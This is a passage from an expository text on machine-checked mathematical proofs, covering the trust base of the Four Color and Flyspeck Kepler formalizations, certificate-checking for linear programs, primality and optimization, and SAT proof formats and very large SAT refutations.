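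### What a reader has to trust and read

Gonthier's original proof relied on general-purpose hardware and software, and the switch to vm_compute added the bytecode machine to them. Nobody has to trust the 633 configurations, the discharge rules or the search programs, because the kernel checks everything that Gonthier wrote specifically for this theorem. An independent checker would have to repeat all the colouring computations, since the stored proof leaves them out.

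A reader also has to confirm that the formal statement is the Four Color Theorem. Gonthier first proved the theorem for hypermaps, but a reader would have had to understand about 5,000 lines of technical definitions to be sure that this version was about ordinary maps. Gonthier then proved that the version for ordinary maps follows from the hypermap version, by laying a fine grid over the map and replacing each region with a block of grid squares.

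This extra step made the proof longer, but a reader now needs to read only the short definitions of plane topology and the real numbers mentioned earlier. *The Four Colour Theorem* (Gonthier, 2008) describes the other 99.8% of the proof as "self-checking".

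## The Kepler conjecture: one proof spread over two proof assistants

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. In that arrangement, the face-centred cubic packing, the balls fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Johannes Kepler published the conjecture in 1611, and Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. The proof had about 300 pages of text and relied on three large computer calculations.

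The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to twelve referees. They found the claims they checked essentially correct, but after four or five years they were exhausted and said they were only 99% certain of the whole proof. The full proof came out in 2006. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to formalize it. *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2017) is the official account. The project ran from January 2003 to August 2014, took about 20 person-years of work and produced about half a million lines of proof script.

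Gonthier checked the whole Four Color proof with a single kernel that includes an evaluator. The Flyspeck team did most of their work in HOL Light, whose kernel is a few hundred lines long and has no evaluator. They did one of the three calculations in Isabelle/HOL, and no single kernel has checked the complete proof.

### From infinitely many balls to a list of graphs

The formal statement uses balls of radius 1 and describes a packing by the set V of their centres, which must be at least 2 apart. It reads:

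*For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, at most πr³/√18 + cr² points of V lie inside a ball of radius r around the origin.*

The large ball has r³ times the volume of a small one, so dividing by r³ turns this into an upper bound on density, π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for small balls that stick out at the edge and shrinks to zero as r grows.

Flyspeck does not certify the 1998 proof. Hales rewrote it using a new way of dividing space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, which made the text much shorter but required longer calculations. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. The revised proof has four main steps:

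1. Dividing space into cells reduces the conjecture to a claim about one ball and its near neighbours, whose centres are between 2 and 2.52 away. A neighbour at distance t gets the score (2.52 − t)/0.52, which is 1 if it touches the central ball and 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the face-centred cubic packing, each ball touches twelve others and the total is exactly 12.
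2. Suppose that some arrangement scores more than 12. Projecting the neighbours' centres onto the central ball, and joining those that are close together, gives a graph with no crossing lines. This graph must meet a list of conditions that Hales calls tameness.
3. A computer lists every tame graph.
4. For each graph on the list, a computer shows that no real arrangement of balls can produce it.

The argument also relies throughout on inequalities about distances, angles and volumes, and proving these was the largest calculation of all.

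### Tame graphs: generated code in Isabelle

Hales had listed the tame graphs with a Java program. In *Flyspeck I*, Nipkow, Bauer and Schultz rewrote that program as functions in Isabelle's logic. The program starts with a single polygon whose outer face is marked finished and whose inner face is marked unfinished. At each step it takes an unfinished face and divides it, in every permitted way, into one finished face and any number of unfinished ones. It abandons a partial graph once it can no longer be completed to a tame one.

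The proof needed a theorem that the archive, a stored file of graphs, contains every tame graph up to relabelling. A long interactive proof shows that the program produces every tame graph. Isabelle then runs the program and confirms that every graph it produces matches one in the archive. The program's test for tameness is deliberately loose, so it may let through a graph that is not tame, but this only adds a case to rule out in the next stage of the proof.

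For the 1998 definition of tameness, the program went through about 20 million partial and finished graphs, and the archive shrank from 5,128 graphs to 2,771. The revised definition raised the number of graphs the program went through to 2 billion and the size of the archive to 18,762. Isabelle ran out of memory, so Nipkow redesigned the program to discard most duplicates as it went. The program now finishes in a few hours.

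Isabelle used its code generator to run the program, so the kernel did not check this run. Hales and colleagues judged that deriving the list by inference would take far too much time and memory.

Even with that shortcut, the verified program was more reliable than the one it replaced. Nipkow reports in *Verified Efficient Enumeration of Plane Graphs Modulo Isomorphism* that Hales's Java program had missed two graphs in the revised archive. Hales traced the fault to code that used symmetry to shorten the search. The bug had been there since 1998 but, by luck, had not affected the original list.

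### Linear programs: weights from outside, sums in the kernel

Each tame graph gives a system of inequalities that the distances and angles in a real arrangement would have to satisfy. Most of these inequalities are nonlinear, and HOL Light replaces the nonlinear ones with weaker linear ones. For example, suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4. These three cannot all be true, so the original two cannot both be true, even though the new system does not require y to equal x².

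For about half the graphs, the linear version is too weak to produce a contradiction. The procedure then splits the problem into cases, such as x ≤ a and x ≥ a for some number a, until each case produces a contradiction. This gives 43,078 linear programs in total.

For each system of inequalities, an outside program finds weights that make them add up to a contradiction. HOL Light then does the addition, and every step goes through its kernel. If the weights are wrong, the proof fails. The 43,078 checks take about 15 hours on one 2.4 GHz computer, not counting the time to find the weights.

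### Nonlinear inequalities: 5,000 processor-hours of inference

*Formal Verification of Nonlinear Inequalities with Taylor Interval Approximations* (Solovyev and Hales, 2013) counts 985 nonlinear inequalities in Flyspeck. A typical one requires a function to stay below zero for every input in a given box. The functions have at most six variables, because the lengths of a tetrahedron's six edges determine its shape. They include square roots and arctangents.

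HOL Light proves the nonlinear inequalities by interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. The method's main weakness is that it treats repeated occurrences of a variable as if they could have different values. Solovyev and Hales illustrate this with the claim that x − arctan x < 1 for x between 0 and 1. Here x lies in [0, 1] and arctan x lies in [0, 0.79], so interval arithmetic puts the difference in [−0.79, 1]. The upper limit is not below 1, so the attempt fails, although the true maximum is only about 0.21.

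Taylor's theorem gives a tighter limit. If y is the midpoint of an interval that extends a distance w on either side, then for every x in the interval

f(x) ≤ f(y) + |f′(y)| · w + ½ · M · w²

where M is an upper limit on the size of f″ over the whole interval. In the example y and w are both 0.5, f(y) is at most 0.04, |f′(y)| is at most 0.21 and M is 2. The limit is therefore 0.04 + 0.105 + 0.25 = 0.395, which is comfortably below 1.

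If even this limit is too high, the procedure cuts the box in half along its longest side and tries each half. If the function only rises, or only falls, in some direction, checking one face of the box is enough. An ordinary program makes these choices in advance, using the processor's fast arithmetic, and records them. HOL Light then follows the record and proves each step, including every sum and product, so the proof does not depend on the processor's floating-point unit.

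That makes the arithmetic extremely slow. Alexey Solovyev, who wrote the HOL Light procedure, sped it up in several ways:

- It works in a large base, such as 200, instead of binary.
- It looks up single-digit sums and products in tables of theorems proved beforehand.
- It uses the fewest digits that will settle each step.
- It stores results that it may need again.

Even so, in the 2013 tests it was 2,000 to 4,000 times slower than a C++ program that did the same job without producing a formal proof. One inequality took 8 seconds in C++ and more than four hours in HOL Light. The C++ program could check the full set in about 10 hours, but Solovyev and Hales estimated that HOL Light would need more than four years on a single computer.

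In the final run, in July and August 2014, HOL Light proved all the inequalities in about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The team had split them into more than 23,000 pieces and used 32 cores at once, so the work took less than a week. A second run at Radboud University that October gave identical results but used about 9,370 processor-hours over six days. The Radboud machines used hyperthreading, in which two tasks share one core, and this may explain part of the difference.

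The rest of the HOL Light proof is the formalized text, which takes about five hours to run. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, Adams puts it at 1.3 billion elementary inferences.

| Part | Size | System | Time | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the proof | 1.3 billion inferences | HOL Light | About 5 hours | HOL Light's kernel |
| Tame graphs | 2 billion graphs examined, 18,762 in the archive | Isabelle/HOL | A few hours | Generated ML code, outside the kernel |
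| Linear programs | 43,078 | HOL Light | About 15 hours | HOL Light's kernel |
| Nonlinear inequalities | 985, in more than 23,000 pieces | HOL Light | About 5,000 processor-hours | HOL Light's kernel, in about 600 separate sessions |

### How the pieces join

The final theorem in HOL Light is:

```
|- the_nonlinear_inequalities /\
   import_tame_classification
   ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

The symbol at the start marks a proved theorem, /\ means "and", and ==> means "implies". HOL Light's kernel has therefore proved that the Kepler conjecture follows from two assumptions, the nonlinear inequalities and the list of tame graphs, which come from outside this proof. The proof itself includes the text and the linear programs.

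The inequalities had already been proved in HOL Light, but the proof was spread over about 600 sessions. An LCF kernel keeps theorems only in the memory of a running session, so another session must prove them again to use them. The team therefore modified HOL Light. When a session proves a theorem, the system writes out the statement with the full history of every constant, type and axiom behind it, and saves an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of this text, to disk. The modified version accepts a theorem without proof if it finds the matching hash. The team used it only to combine the pieces into one theorem stating that all the inequalities are true, which also confirmed that no piece was missing.

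The Isabelle result is not a HOL Light theorem. Someone translated its statement into HOL Light by hand, including the definitions of plane graphs and tameness and everything those depend on. Both systems generate the archive from the same file. Hales and colleagues list a few small differences between the two versions, such as how each system treats the first item of an empty list, and argue that the proof does not depend on them.

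They also explain why a theorem proved in Isabelle should be true in HOL Light. A tame graph has at most fifteen nodes, so the claim covers a finite number of cases. In principle, someone could write it as one enormous formula of true-or-false variables, which would be true in both logics or in neither. This is a convincing reason to believe that a correctly translated statement carries over, but it is no evidence that the translation is correct, and a mistake is more likely there.

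An error in translating the definition of tameness could invalidate the proof only if it made the HOL Light version looser than the Isabelle one. The HOL Light proof would then assume that the archive covers graphs that the Isabelle search did not include. If the HOL Light version were stricter, the proof that every counterexample gives a tame graph would either fail or still be valid.

The definition of a plane graph has had a further test. It describes the drawing procedure from Hales's old program, but the rest of the HOL Light proof uses hypermaps, as Gonthier's proof did. Hales therefore had to prove in HOL Light that the two were compatible, which would have been difficult if the translated definition had left graphs out.

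### What a reader has to trust

Flyspeck adds several things to the trusted base of an ordinary HOL Light proof:

- Isabelle, whose core Adams puts at roughly 18,000 lines, compared with 2,300 for HOL Light's
- Isabelle's code generator, and the ML system that ran the generated program
- the hand translation of one statement and its definitions
- the modified HOL Light, and the saved fingerprints as evidence that the separate sessions really proved their theorems.

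Gonthier's defence of relying on widely used tools also applies to Isabelle and, to a lesser extent, its code generator, but not to the translation or the fingerprints, which exist only for this proof. Hales and colleagues call the translation their "single greatest vulnerability to error".

Hales (2024) reports in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that at least three groups have checked every part of the project: the team itself, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Rerunning the files would expose a faulty machine or an unfinished session, but not a mistranslated definition, which would produce the same result every time.

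### Adams's audit

Mark Adams audited the proof more sceptically, on the principle that an auditor should assume malice and not just honest mistakes. He had been one of Flyspeck's project managers, according to the completion announcement by Hales, Solovyev and Hoang (2014). He acknowledges that his audit was partial and not independent.

One of Adams's concerns was HOL Light. The LCF design relies on the programming language to stop code outside the kernel from creating theorems, but OCaml, the language of HOL Light, has an undocumented function that bypasses the type checker. To show the danger, Adams took a Flyspeck lemma about angles, changed an exponent from 2 to 4 and added a few characters of code that used this function. HOL Light accepted the false lemma. A reader would be unlikely to notice such a change among half a million lines.

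Adams addressed this by recording the inferences that HOL Light makes and replaying them in a fresh system, which never runs the original scripts. The doctored script would have failed at the recording stage. For the text of the proof, recording took about 7 hours and produced 159 megabytes of compressed files. HOL Light replayed them in just over 30 minutes, while HOL Zero, a related prover that Adams designed to be especially trustworthy, took about 6 hours. Both systems produced the same theorem with no extra axioms.

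This is strong evidence that the text of the proof is sound. But the audit did not cover the three calculations. Adams began to review the definitions behind the conjecture but did not review the theorem's assumptions, because they are huge when written out in full. The hand translation is in one of those assumptions, so the audit did not check the part that worried the Flyspeck team most.

### Attempts to use one system

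Adams considered two ways to combine the parts of the proof in one proof assistant. One was to redo the tame graphs by inference and import all 600 sessions of inequalities into a single HOL Light session, which might take about a month of processing. The other was to leave the tame graphs in Isabelle and move the rest there. A tool by Cezary Kaliszyk and Alexander Krauss had already transferred an incomplete version of the text from HOL Light to Isabelle.

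Hales describes unpublished work towards the first option in 2018. Freek Wiedijk translated the tame graph program automatically from Isabelle to OCaml, and John Harrison turned the result into HOL Light definitions, partly by hand. Solovyev then built a tool that runs such definitions quickly while using only the kernel's inference rules. His experiments suggested that HOL Light could check the list in about 3,000 hours. Someone would still have to confirm that Harrison's definitions agree with the ones in the existing proof.

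When Hales wrote this account in 2022, the merger was still unfinished, and he called the hand translation the weakest link in the project. The Isabelle part remains in use as a separate development, and *Tame Plane Graphs* (Bauer and Nipkow, 2026) documents its August 2026 version.

### Machine time instead of a larger kernel

Flyspeck used both solutions to the problem of slow kernels. For the tame graphs, the team trusted generated code, and the check took a few hours instead of an estimated 3,000. For the inequalities, they kept to HOL Light's inference rules, and the calculation took about 5,000 processor-hours. Ordinary code does the same calculation in about 10, so the small kernel made it roughly 500 times slower, though the machines differed.

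Harrison had argued in 1995 that a constant factor seldom decides whether a problem can be solved, and the inequalities support this. It helped that they split into thousands of independent pieces, which 32 cores could share. An indivisible calculation of the same size would have taken about seven months. The 3,000 hours for the tame graphs are also fewer than the team had already spent on the inequalities, so labour was probably a bigger obstacle to a single-system proof than computing time.

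With its larger kernel, Coq could check the whole Four Color Theorem as one development, with no assumptions left over and nothing to translate. HOL Light's kernel is far smaller, but it is slow, so the team needed many sessions and, because of those sessions, a modified HOL Light that accepts theorems from a file. A reader of the Flyspeck proof therefore has to trust more than the small kernel.

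More efficient proofs could remove the need for some of that extra trust without enlarging the kernel. Hales points out that the current procedure wastefully recalculates its bounds on second derivatives every time it splits a box, and spends most of its time on small boxes where a function comes very close to zero. He thinks further work on these problems might let a single laptop run the whole check.

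## Certificates that are cheaper to check than to find

For each of Flyspeck's linear programs, an outside program found a set of weights, and HOL Light's kernel only had to multiply and add. The weights are a certificate, which is extra output from an untrusted program that lets a simpler program check the answer. The program that finds the weights can be long, fast and buggy without putting the theorem at risk.

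*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that returns a certificate with every answer. A separate checker reads the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the answer. The paper's introductory example is a program that decides whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program prints only "yes" or "no", and the user has to trust it. A certifying program that answers "yes" also prints a colouring. If it answers "no", it prints a closed loop with an odd number of links, which rules out a colouring because the colours would have to alternate all the way around.

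Three things must hold:

- Every input has a certificate for its correct answer, and the algorithm finds one.
- Checking a certificate is easy.
- A simple proof shows that any answer the checker accepts is right.

Soundness depends only on the last two. A user who sees an odd loop does not need to know that every uncolourable network contains one. If the algorithm fails to find a certificate, the user gets no answer rather than a wrong one.

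The requirement for a simple proof rules out using a log of every step a program took as the certificate. A checker could easily confirm that the log follows the program, but the answer would be right only if the program was correct. McConnell and colleagues show that adding a formal proof of the program's correctness makes the log a valid certificate, though they admit that this method is not practical. Checking the log also takes about as long as running the program.

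### A linear program and its multipliers

Suppose we want to make x + y as large as possible, where x and y are at least 0 and

- x + 2y ≤ 4
- 3x + y ≤ 6

A solver returns 14/5, with x = 8/5 and y = 6/5. Substituting these values shows that both inequalities hold and that x + y is 14/5, so the maximum is at least that. To show that nothing larger is possible, the solver also returns the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5. Multiplying the first inequality by 2/5 and the second by 1/5, and adding the results, gives

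x + y ≤ 8/5 + 6/5 = 14/5

The multipliers solve a linear program of their own, called the dual. Any multipliers that satisfy the dual's constraints give an upper bound on the original program's maximum, and the proof of this fact takes two lines. The user needs only this fact to check a bound. A harder theorem, strong duality, guarantees that some multipliers give exactly the maximum if both programs have solutions that satisfy their constraints.

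With m inequalities and n variables, a full check takes 2mn + m + n multiplications, 2mn − 2 additions and 2m + 2n + 1 comparisons, which is 27 operations for the example. The simplest way to solve the problem is to try every corner of the permitted region. Each corner lies where two of the four boundary lines meet, so there are six pairs to try. Finding where two lines meet takes about 11 operations, so the search takes about 66, plus tests of which points are permitted.

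| Size | Operations to check | Possible corners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, 2 inequalities | 27 | 6 |
| 20 variables, 20 inequalities | 1,719 | 138 billion |

Real solvers use methods such as simplex, which moves from one corner to a better one instead of trying them all. Each move on the larger problem takes roughly 900 operations, so if simplex needs 40 moves, solving takes about 35,000 operations, or 20 times as many as checking. The checker is also much simpler, since it needs no rules for choosing a move.

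Most solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so they might return 1.6000001 instead of 8/5, which would fail an exact check. McConnell and colleagues describe a remedy in which the solver reports which inequalities hold with equality at the best point. Here both do, so solving x + 2y = 4 and 3x + y = 6 in exact fractions gives x = 8/5 and y = 6/5, which can then be checked exactly.

### Proving that a number is prime

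A certificate can also be the input to a reflective proof, in which the kernel runs a verified checking program. Such proofs can show that a number is prime even when it is far too large for simple methods. Testing every possible divisor of a 44-digit prime up to its square root would take more than 10²¹ divisions.

Henry Pocklington published the underlying theorem in 1914. To prove that n is prime, a Pocklington certificate gives a number a and some of the prime factors of n − 1, with their powers. Let F be the product of those powers. The checker confirms that:

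1. F divides n − 1, and F is greater than the square root of n.
2. Dividing aⁿ⁻¹ by n leaves remainder 1.
3. For each listed prime p, the number a^((n−1)/p) − 1 has no factor in common with n.
4. Each listed prime really is prime, using a smaller certificate if necessary.

For n = 127, n − 1 = 126 = 2 × 3² × 7. A certificate can use a = 3 and F = 2 × 3² = 18, which is greater than √127 ≈ 11.3. Dividing 3¹²⁶ by 127 leaves remainder 1. The other powers to check are 3⁶³ and 3⁴², which leave remainders 126 and 107. Subtracting 1 gives 125 and 106, and neither shares a factor with 127.

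To see why this is enough, suppose that a prime q divides 127, and let d be the smallest positive power for which 3ᵈ leaves remainder 1 when divided by q. Check 2 implies that d divides 126, and check 3 implies that d divides neither 63 nor 42. A divisor of 126 that does not divide 63 must be even, and one that does not divide 42 must be a multiple of 9. So d is a multiple of 18. By Fermat's little theorem, d divides q − 1, so q is at least 19. If 127 were not prime, it would have a prime factor no greater than 11, so 127 is prime.

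The checker can compute the powers quickly. Repeated squaring gives 3¹²⁶ in 11 multiplications, and replacing each result with its remainder keeps the numbers small.

In 2006, Grégoire, Théry and Werner, in *A computational approach to Pocklington certificates in type theory*, built a checker of this kind in Coq. They used a later version of the theorem, in which F only has to exceed roughly the cube root of n. A C program of 1,721 lines finds the certificates, and nobody has to trust it. They compared their proofs with earlier ones by Olga Caprotti and Martijn Oostdijk, who had used similar certificates but written out the checks as logical steps:

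| Digits in the prime | Size, longhand | Size, reflective | Time, longhand | Time, reflective, lazy conversion | Time, reflective, bytecode machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94 KB | 0.45 KB | 3.98 seconds | 1.50 seconds | 0.50 seconds |
| 19 | 223 KB | 0.66 KB | 17.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 0.66 seconds |
| 44 | 1.2 MB | 0.80 KB | 351 seconds | 338 seconds | 2.77 seconds |
| 200 | not tested | 2.0 KB | not tested | not tested | 191 seconds |

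For the 44-digit prime, reflection made the proof 1,500 times smaller but reduced the time by only 4%. The bytecode machine then made the check 122 times as fast. The certificate removed the search, but the remaining arithmetic was slow without a good evaluator, partly because this version of Coq stored numbers as lists of binary digits.

Certificates were sometimes hard to find because the C program had to factor part of n − 1. It could do this for most primes of up to 100 digits, but beyond that, success depended on n − 1 having enough small factors. The Isabelle development *Pratt's Primality Certificates* proves that every prime has a short certificate of a closely related kind, but this does not make one easier to find.

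A direct calculation can also be faster than checking a certificate. Mersenne numbers, which are one less than a power of 2, have a special primality test that needs no factoring. For a 969-digit Mersenne prime, Coq took about 26 hours to check the Pocklington certificate and 4 hours to run the test. The test also worked for a 1,332-digit prime for which Grégoire and colleagues could not build a certificate.

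### Where the checker runs

Certificates take the search out of the trusted base, and the safest place to run the checker is the kernel. The Lean library PrimeCert checks Pocklington certificates there, without native_decide. Its certificate for a 60-digit prime is only a few lines long. Lean's built-in arithmetic suits these checks, which mostly involve multiplying and dividing large whole numbers.

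The kernel can check much larger certificates too. *Improved bounds for universal convex covers of unit arcs* (2026) concerns convex shapes that can cover every curve of length 1. Search programs, which may use floating-point arithmetic, produce certificates made of exact fractions, and Lean's kernel checks them. The certificates for the paper's two bounds fill 24,287 and 1,636 generated Lean files.

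Compiled code checks certificates faster than the kernel does, but it adds a compiler to the trusted base. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) compares both approaches on the same certificates, which prove that a system of inequalities such as 3x + 5y ≥ 4 has no solution when every variable must be 0 or 1. Szeider used them to find the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. For a network of 29 points, building a step-by-step proof and checking it in the kernel took 20 seconds, while the compiled checker took less than 1. From 37 points onwards, the kernel method exceeded its one-minute limit. The compiled checker took 200 seconds to check a certificate of about 63,000 lines for a network of 101 points.

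A verified program outside the proof assistant can be faster still, but it only accepts or rejects the certificate, whereas Szeider's method produces a Lean theorem that other proofs can use.

LEDA, an algorithm library that Mehlhorn and Näher began in the 1980s, popularized certificates, but its checkers were unverified. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* describes earlier work that used Isabelle to verify several of them. *IsaGraphLib* (Abdulaziz, Ammer and colleagues, 2026) shows how well the verified-program approach can work. It combines verified checkers with fast unverified solvers. For example, to find the cheapest way to send goods through a network, the solver returns a solution and a certificate, and the checker tests a simple property of every link. If the checker rejects the certificate, a slower verified algorithm solves the problem instead, so the user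 still gets a correct answer.

Across 18 families of test problems, the whole process took between 1.16 and 3.69 times as long as the unverified solver alone. For one of the same problems, the team's fully verified algorithm was often 10 to 100 times slower than the best solvers. Verifying only the checker therefore gave the same guarantee about the answer in much less time.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote verified checkers for certificates from several solvers, including Z3. For linear arithmetic, these certificates contain one fraction for each inequality, like the multipliers 2/5 and 1/5. The checkers accepted all 3,726 Z3 answers that a program verifier had relied on when verifying 20 pieces of software. This took about 22 minutes, roughly as long as the original verification. Z3 is no longer in the trusted base for those answers, but Isabelle,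 several compilers and the code that reads the input still are.

### When checking costs more than solving

A certificate for "yes" is often short because it can just be a solution, while a certificate for "no" has to rule out every possible solution. McConnell and colleagues note that a standard kind of certificate showing that a logical formula has no solution can be exponentially longer than the formula. Most complexity theorists doubt that any kind of certificate for "no" is always short.

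To show that something is the best possible, you need a proof that it works and a proof that nothing better exists. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) gives the example of circuits for one step of the AES cipher. Between 2001 and 2026, researchers reduced the best known circuit from 108 gates to 88. Anyone can run the 88-gate circuit to confirm that it works, but nobody has published a proof that a smaller one is impossible. The only published lower bound comes from a simple counting argument, which rules out circuits with fewer than 32 gates.

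Pandey certified both halves of the claim for 121 smaller problems. A counting argument was enough for 10 of them, and the other 111 needed a certificate that no smaller circuit exists. The median certificate was 1.1 megabytes, but the largest was 301 megabytes and took 440 seconds to check.

Checking often takes longer than the search did. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) covers the problem of satisfying as many logical constraints as possible. Writing certificates made the solver only 19% slower in the median case, but checking them took 43 times as long as solving, which the paper considers too slow for practical use. Similar figures are available for other problems:

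| Problem | Checking time compared with solving time |
|---|---|
| Cheapest flows and matchings (Abdulaziz and colleagues) | Up to 2.7 times, including writing the certificate |
| Smallest circuits (Pandey) | 1.9 times |
| Hitting sets, a type of optimization problem | 5.9 times (median) |
| Szeider's network of 101 points | 6.8 times |
| MaxSAT | 43 times (median) |

The hitting-set figure comes from *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), which also shows why people accept the delay. Certificates exposed nine cases where Gurobi, a leading commercial optimizer, had wrongly claimed that a solution was the best possible. Exact SCIP, a solver designed to avoid rounding errors, made four such mistakes.

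These ratios partly reflect how much work has gone into the solvers, and better checkers can reduce them. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues (2025) report that the time needed to write and check certificates for one broad class of optimization problems is now close to that for simpler logical problems, where the tools are more mature.

None of the checkers in the table ran in a kernel. Moving one there would multiply its running time by the kernel's slowdown, and HOL Light's interval arithmetic was thousands of times slower than C++. A certificate that takes 43 times as long to check as to find could then be impractical to check. Running the whole search in the kernel would usually be even slower.

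Some fast algorithms make random choices and have a small chance of giving a wrong answer. McConnell and colleagues explain why these are hard to certify. If such an algorithm could also produce certificates, and a deterministic checker could check them, without either step taking longer than the original algorithm, users could rerun it until the checker accepted. The result would be an algorithm that was never wrong and was equally fast on average. For some problems, no such algorithm is known.

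### A valid certificate for the wrong problem

A certificate proves something about the problem the solver read, which may not be the problem the user meant. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new solver that produces certificates. Its input files can contain temporary assumptions that a later line withdraws. Sundance ignored the withdrawals, found a contradiction with an assumption that no longer applied, and reported that the problem had no solution. Philipp's verified checker accepted the certificate because it was a valid proof about the problem Sundance had passed on.

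Checkers can also misread their input. The widely used checker drat-trim treats a number that starts with 0 as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. If a formula requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, and the second condition is written as −010, drat-trim finds a contradiction that isn't there and accepts a false proof.

In Philipp's remedy, the checker reads the original input itself and accepts only certificates based on assumptions that still apply. This prevents errors like Sundance's, but the code that reads the input becomes part of the trusted base.

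The checker also cannot verify that the original input describes the right problem. *RPX* (2026) certifies rewritten versions of optimization problems, many of them produced by AI agents. Its certificates relate one set of numerical constraints to another, so someone still has to confirm that the constraints match the problem as stated in words.

Szeider closes part of this gap by also writing the translation in Lean. A program turns a network into constraints, and a theorem shows that if the constraints have no solution, the network has no set of unlinked points of the given size. The final result is a theorem about the network, so a reader has to check the definitions of the network and of an unlinked set, but not the constraints.

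## Checking SAT proofs of hundreds of terabytes

SAT solvers produce some of the largest certificates ever checked, up to two petabytes (two million gigabytes). A SAT solver takes a formula built from true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, and each clause is a set of alternatives, such as "a or not b", at least one of which must be true.

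As with other certificates, a "no" answer is harder to check than a "yes". Anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the formula, but "unsatisfiable" means that all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables fail, so the solver also has to output a proof.

### A refutation in two steps

Philipp gives an example with two variables and every combination of signs:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
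4. not a or not b

A solver can refute these by adding two more clauses:

- **Clause 5 is "a".** Suppose a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which makes both alternatives in clause 2 false. This is a contradiction, so a must be true.
- **Clause 6 is empty.** Clause 5 makes a true, so clause 3 forces b to be true, and both alternatives in clause 4 are then false. This contradiction needed no assumption, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver records this as a clause with no alternatives, which can never be true.

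Both steps use unit propagation: when only one alternative in a clause can still be true, it must be true.

DRAT, the standard proof format, lists only the new clauses. With 1 for a, 2 for b, a minus sign for "not" and 0 to end each list, the proof is:

```
1 0
0
```

The LRAT format numbers the new clauses and adds hints:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line means that clause 5 is "a" and clauses 1 and 2, used in that order, lead to the contradiction. A DRAT checker has to search for those clauses, and a single step in a real proof may involve thousands of forced values. An LRAT checker only follows these clause hints, so it can be much simpler. A wrong hint makes the check fail but cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

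Both formats also let the solver delete clauses it no longer needs, which saves memory. Deletion is always safe, because removing a clause cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable.

The "RAT" in both names refers to a step that can add a clause that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Suppose the new clause C contains a. For every existing clause D that contains "not a", the checker confirms that the existing clauses imply "C or the rest of D". If some values satisfy the old formula but make C false, changing a from false to true makes C true. This change could falsify only clauses that contain "not a", but the rest of each such clause is already true, because "C or the rest of D" was true while C was false. The new formula therefore has a solution if the old one did. Solvers use these steps to exploit symmetry.

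### What hints cost and save

Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016), in *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, measured how much hints speed up checking, using GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT that has hints but no RAT steps. The standard DRAT checker, drat-trim, took about 30 hours to check proofs for 280 unsatisfiable problems from SAT competitions. A C program that followed hints took 14 minutes, using an algorithm that fits in 25 lines of Python.

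A program still has to find the hints, but nobody has to trust that program. A modified version of drat-trim spent about 78 hours finding them, which increased the total time. In the largest test, the hints also increased the size of the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes.

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues created LRAT by adding RAT steps in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016). They expected that writing LRAT directly would slow solvers down too much. CaDiCaL, a widely used solver, has written LRAT directly since version 1.7.0, so a separate search for hints is no longer needed.

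### Pythagorean triples: 200 terabytes

Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. They also proved that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

Their formula has one variable for each number, which is true if the number is in the first group. Each triple gives two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5 they are:

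- x₃ or x₄ or x₅
- not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅

Together, these prevent all three numbers from being in the same group. There are 9,472 triples up to 7,825, but 2,136 of them can be ignored. Each of those contains a number that appears in no other remaining triple, so that number can go in whichever group keeps the triple split. Heule and colleagues also put the number 2,520 in the first group, which is safe because the two groups are interchangeable.

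They then used cube-and-conquer. One program split the problem into a million cases, called cubes, each assuming a group for 12 to 49 of the numbers. A solver then refuted each cube separately. The work took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores.

The DRAT proofs of the cubes took up almost 200 terabytes, or 14 terabytes compressed. Heule and colleagues checked them in about 16,000 processor-hours with drat-trim, an unverified checker. They published 68 gigabytes of files describing the cubes instead of the proofs, which a solver could regenerate from these files in about 13,000 processor-hours. Szeider reports in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) that the link to the files was dead in August 2026.

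Cruz-Filipe and colleagues repeated the check with a verified program. They spent 508 processor-days solving the cubes again, 871 adding hints and 2,608 checking the result, about five times as long as the solving. The checker used at most 67 megabytes of memory because it read each proof a little at a time.

### Schur number five: two petabytes

The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which you can colour the numbers from 1 to n with k colours so that no solution of a + b = c is all one colour. S(2) is 4. If 1 is red, 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red and 3 must be blue. Then 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

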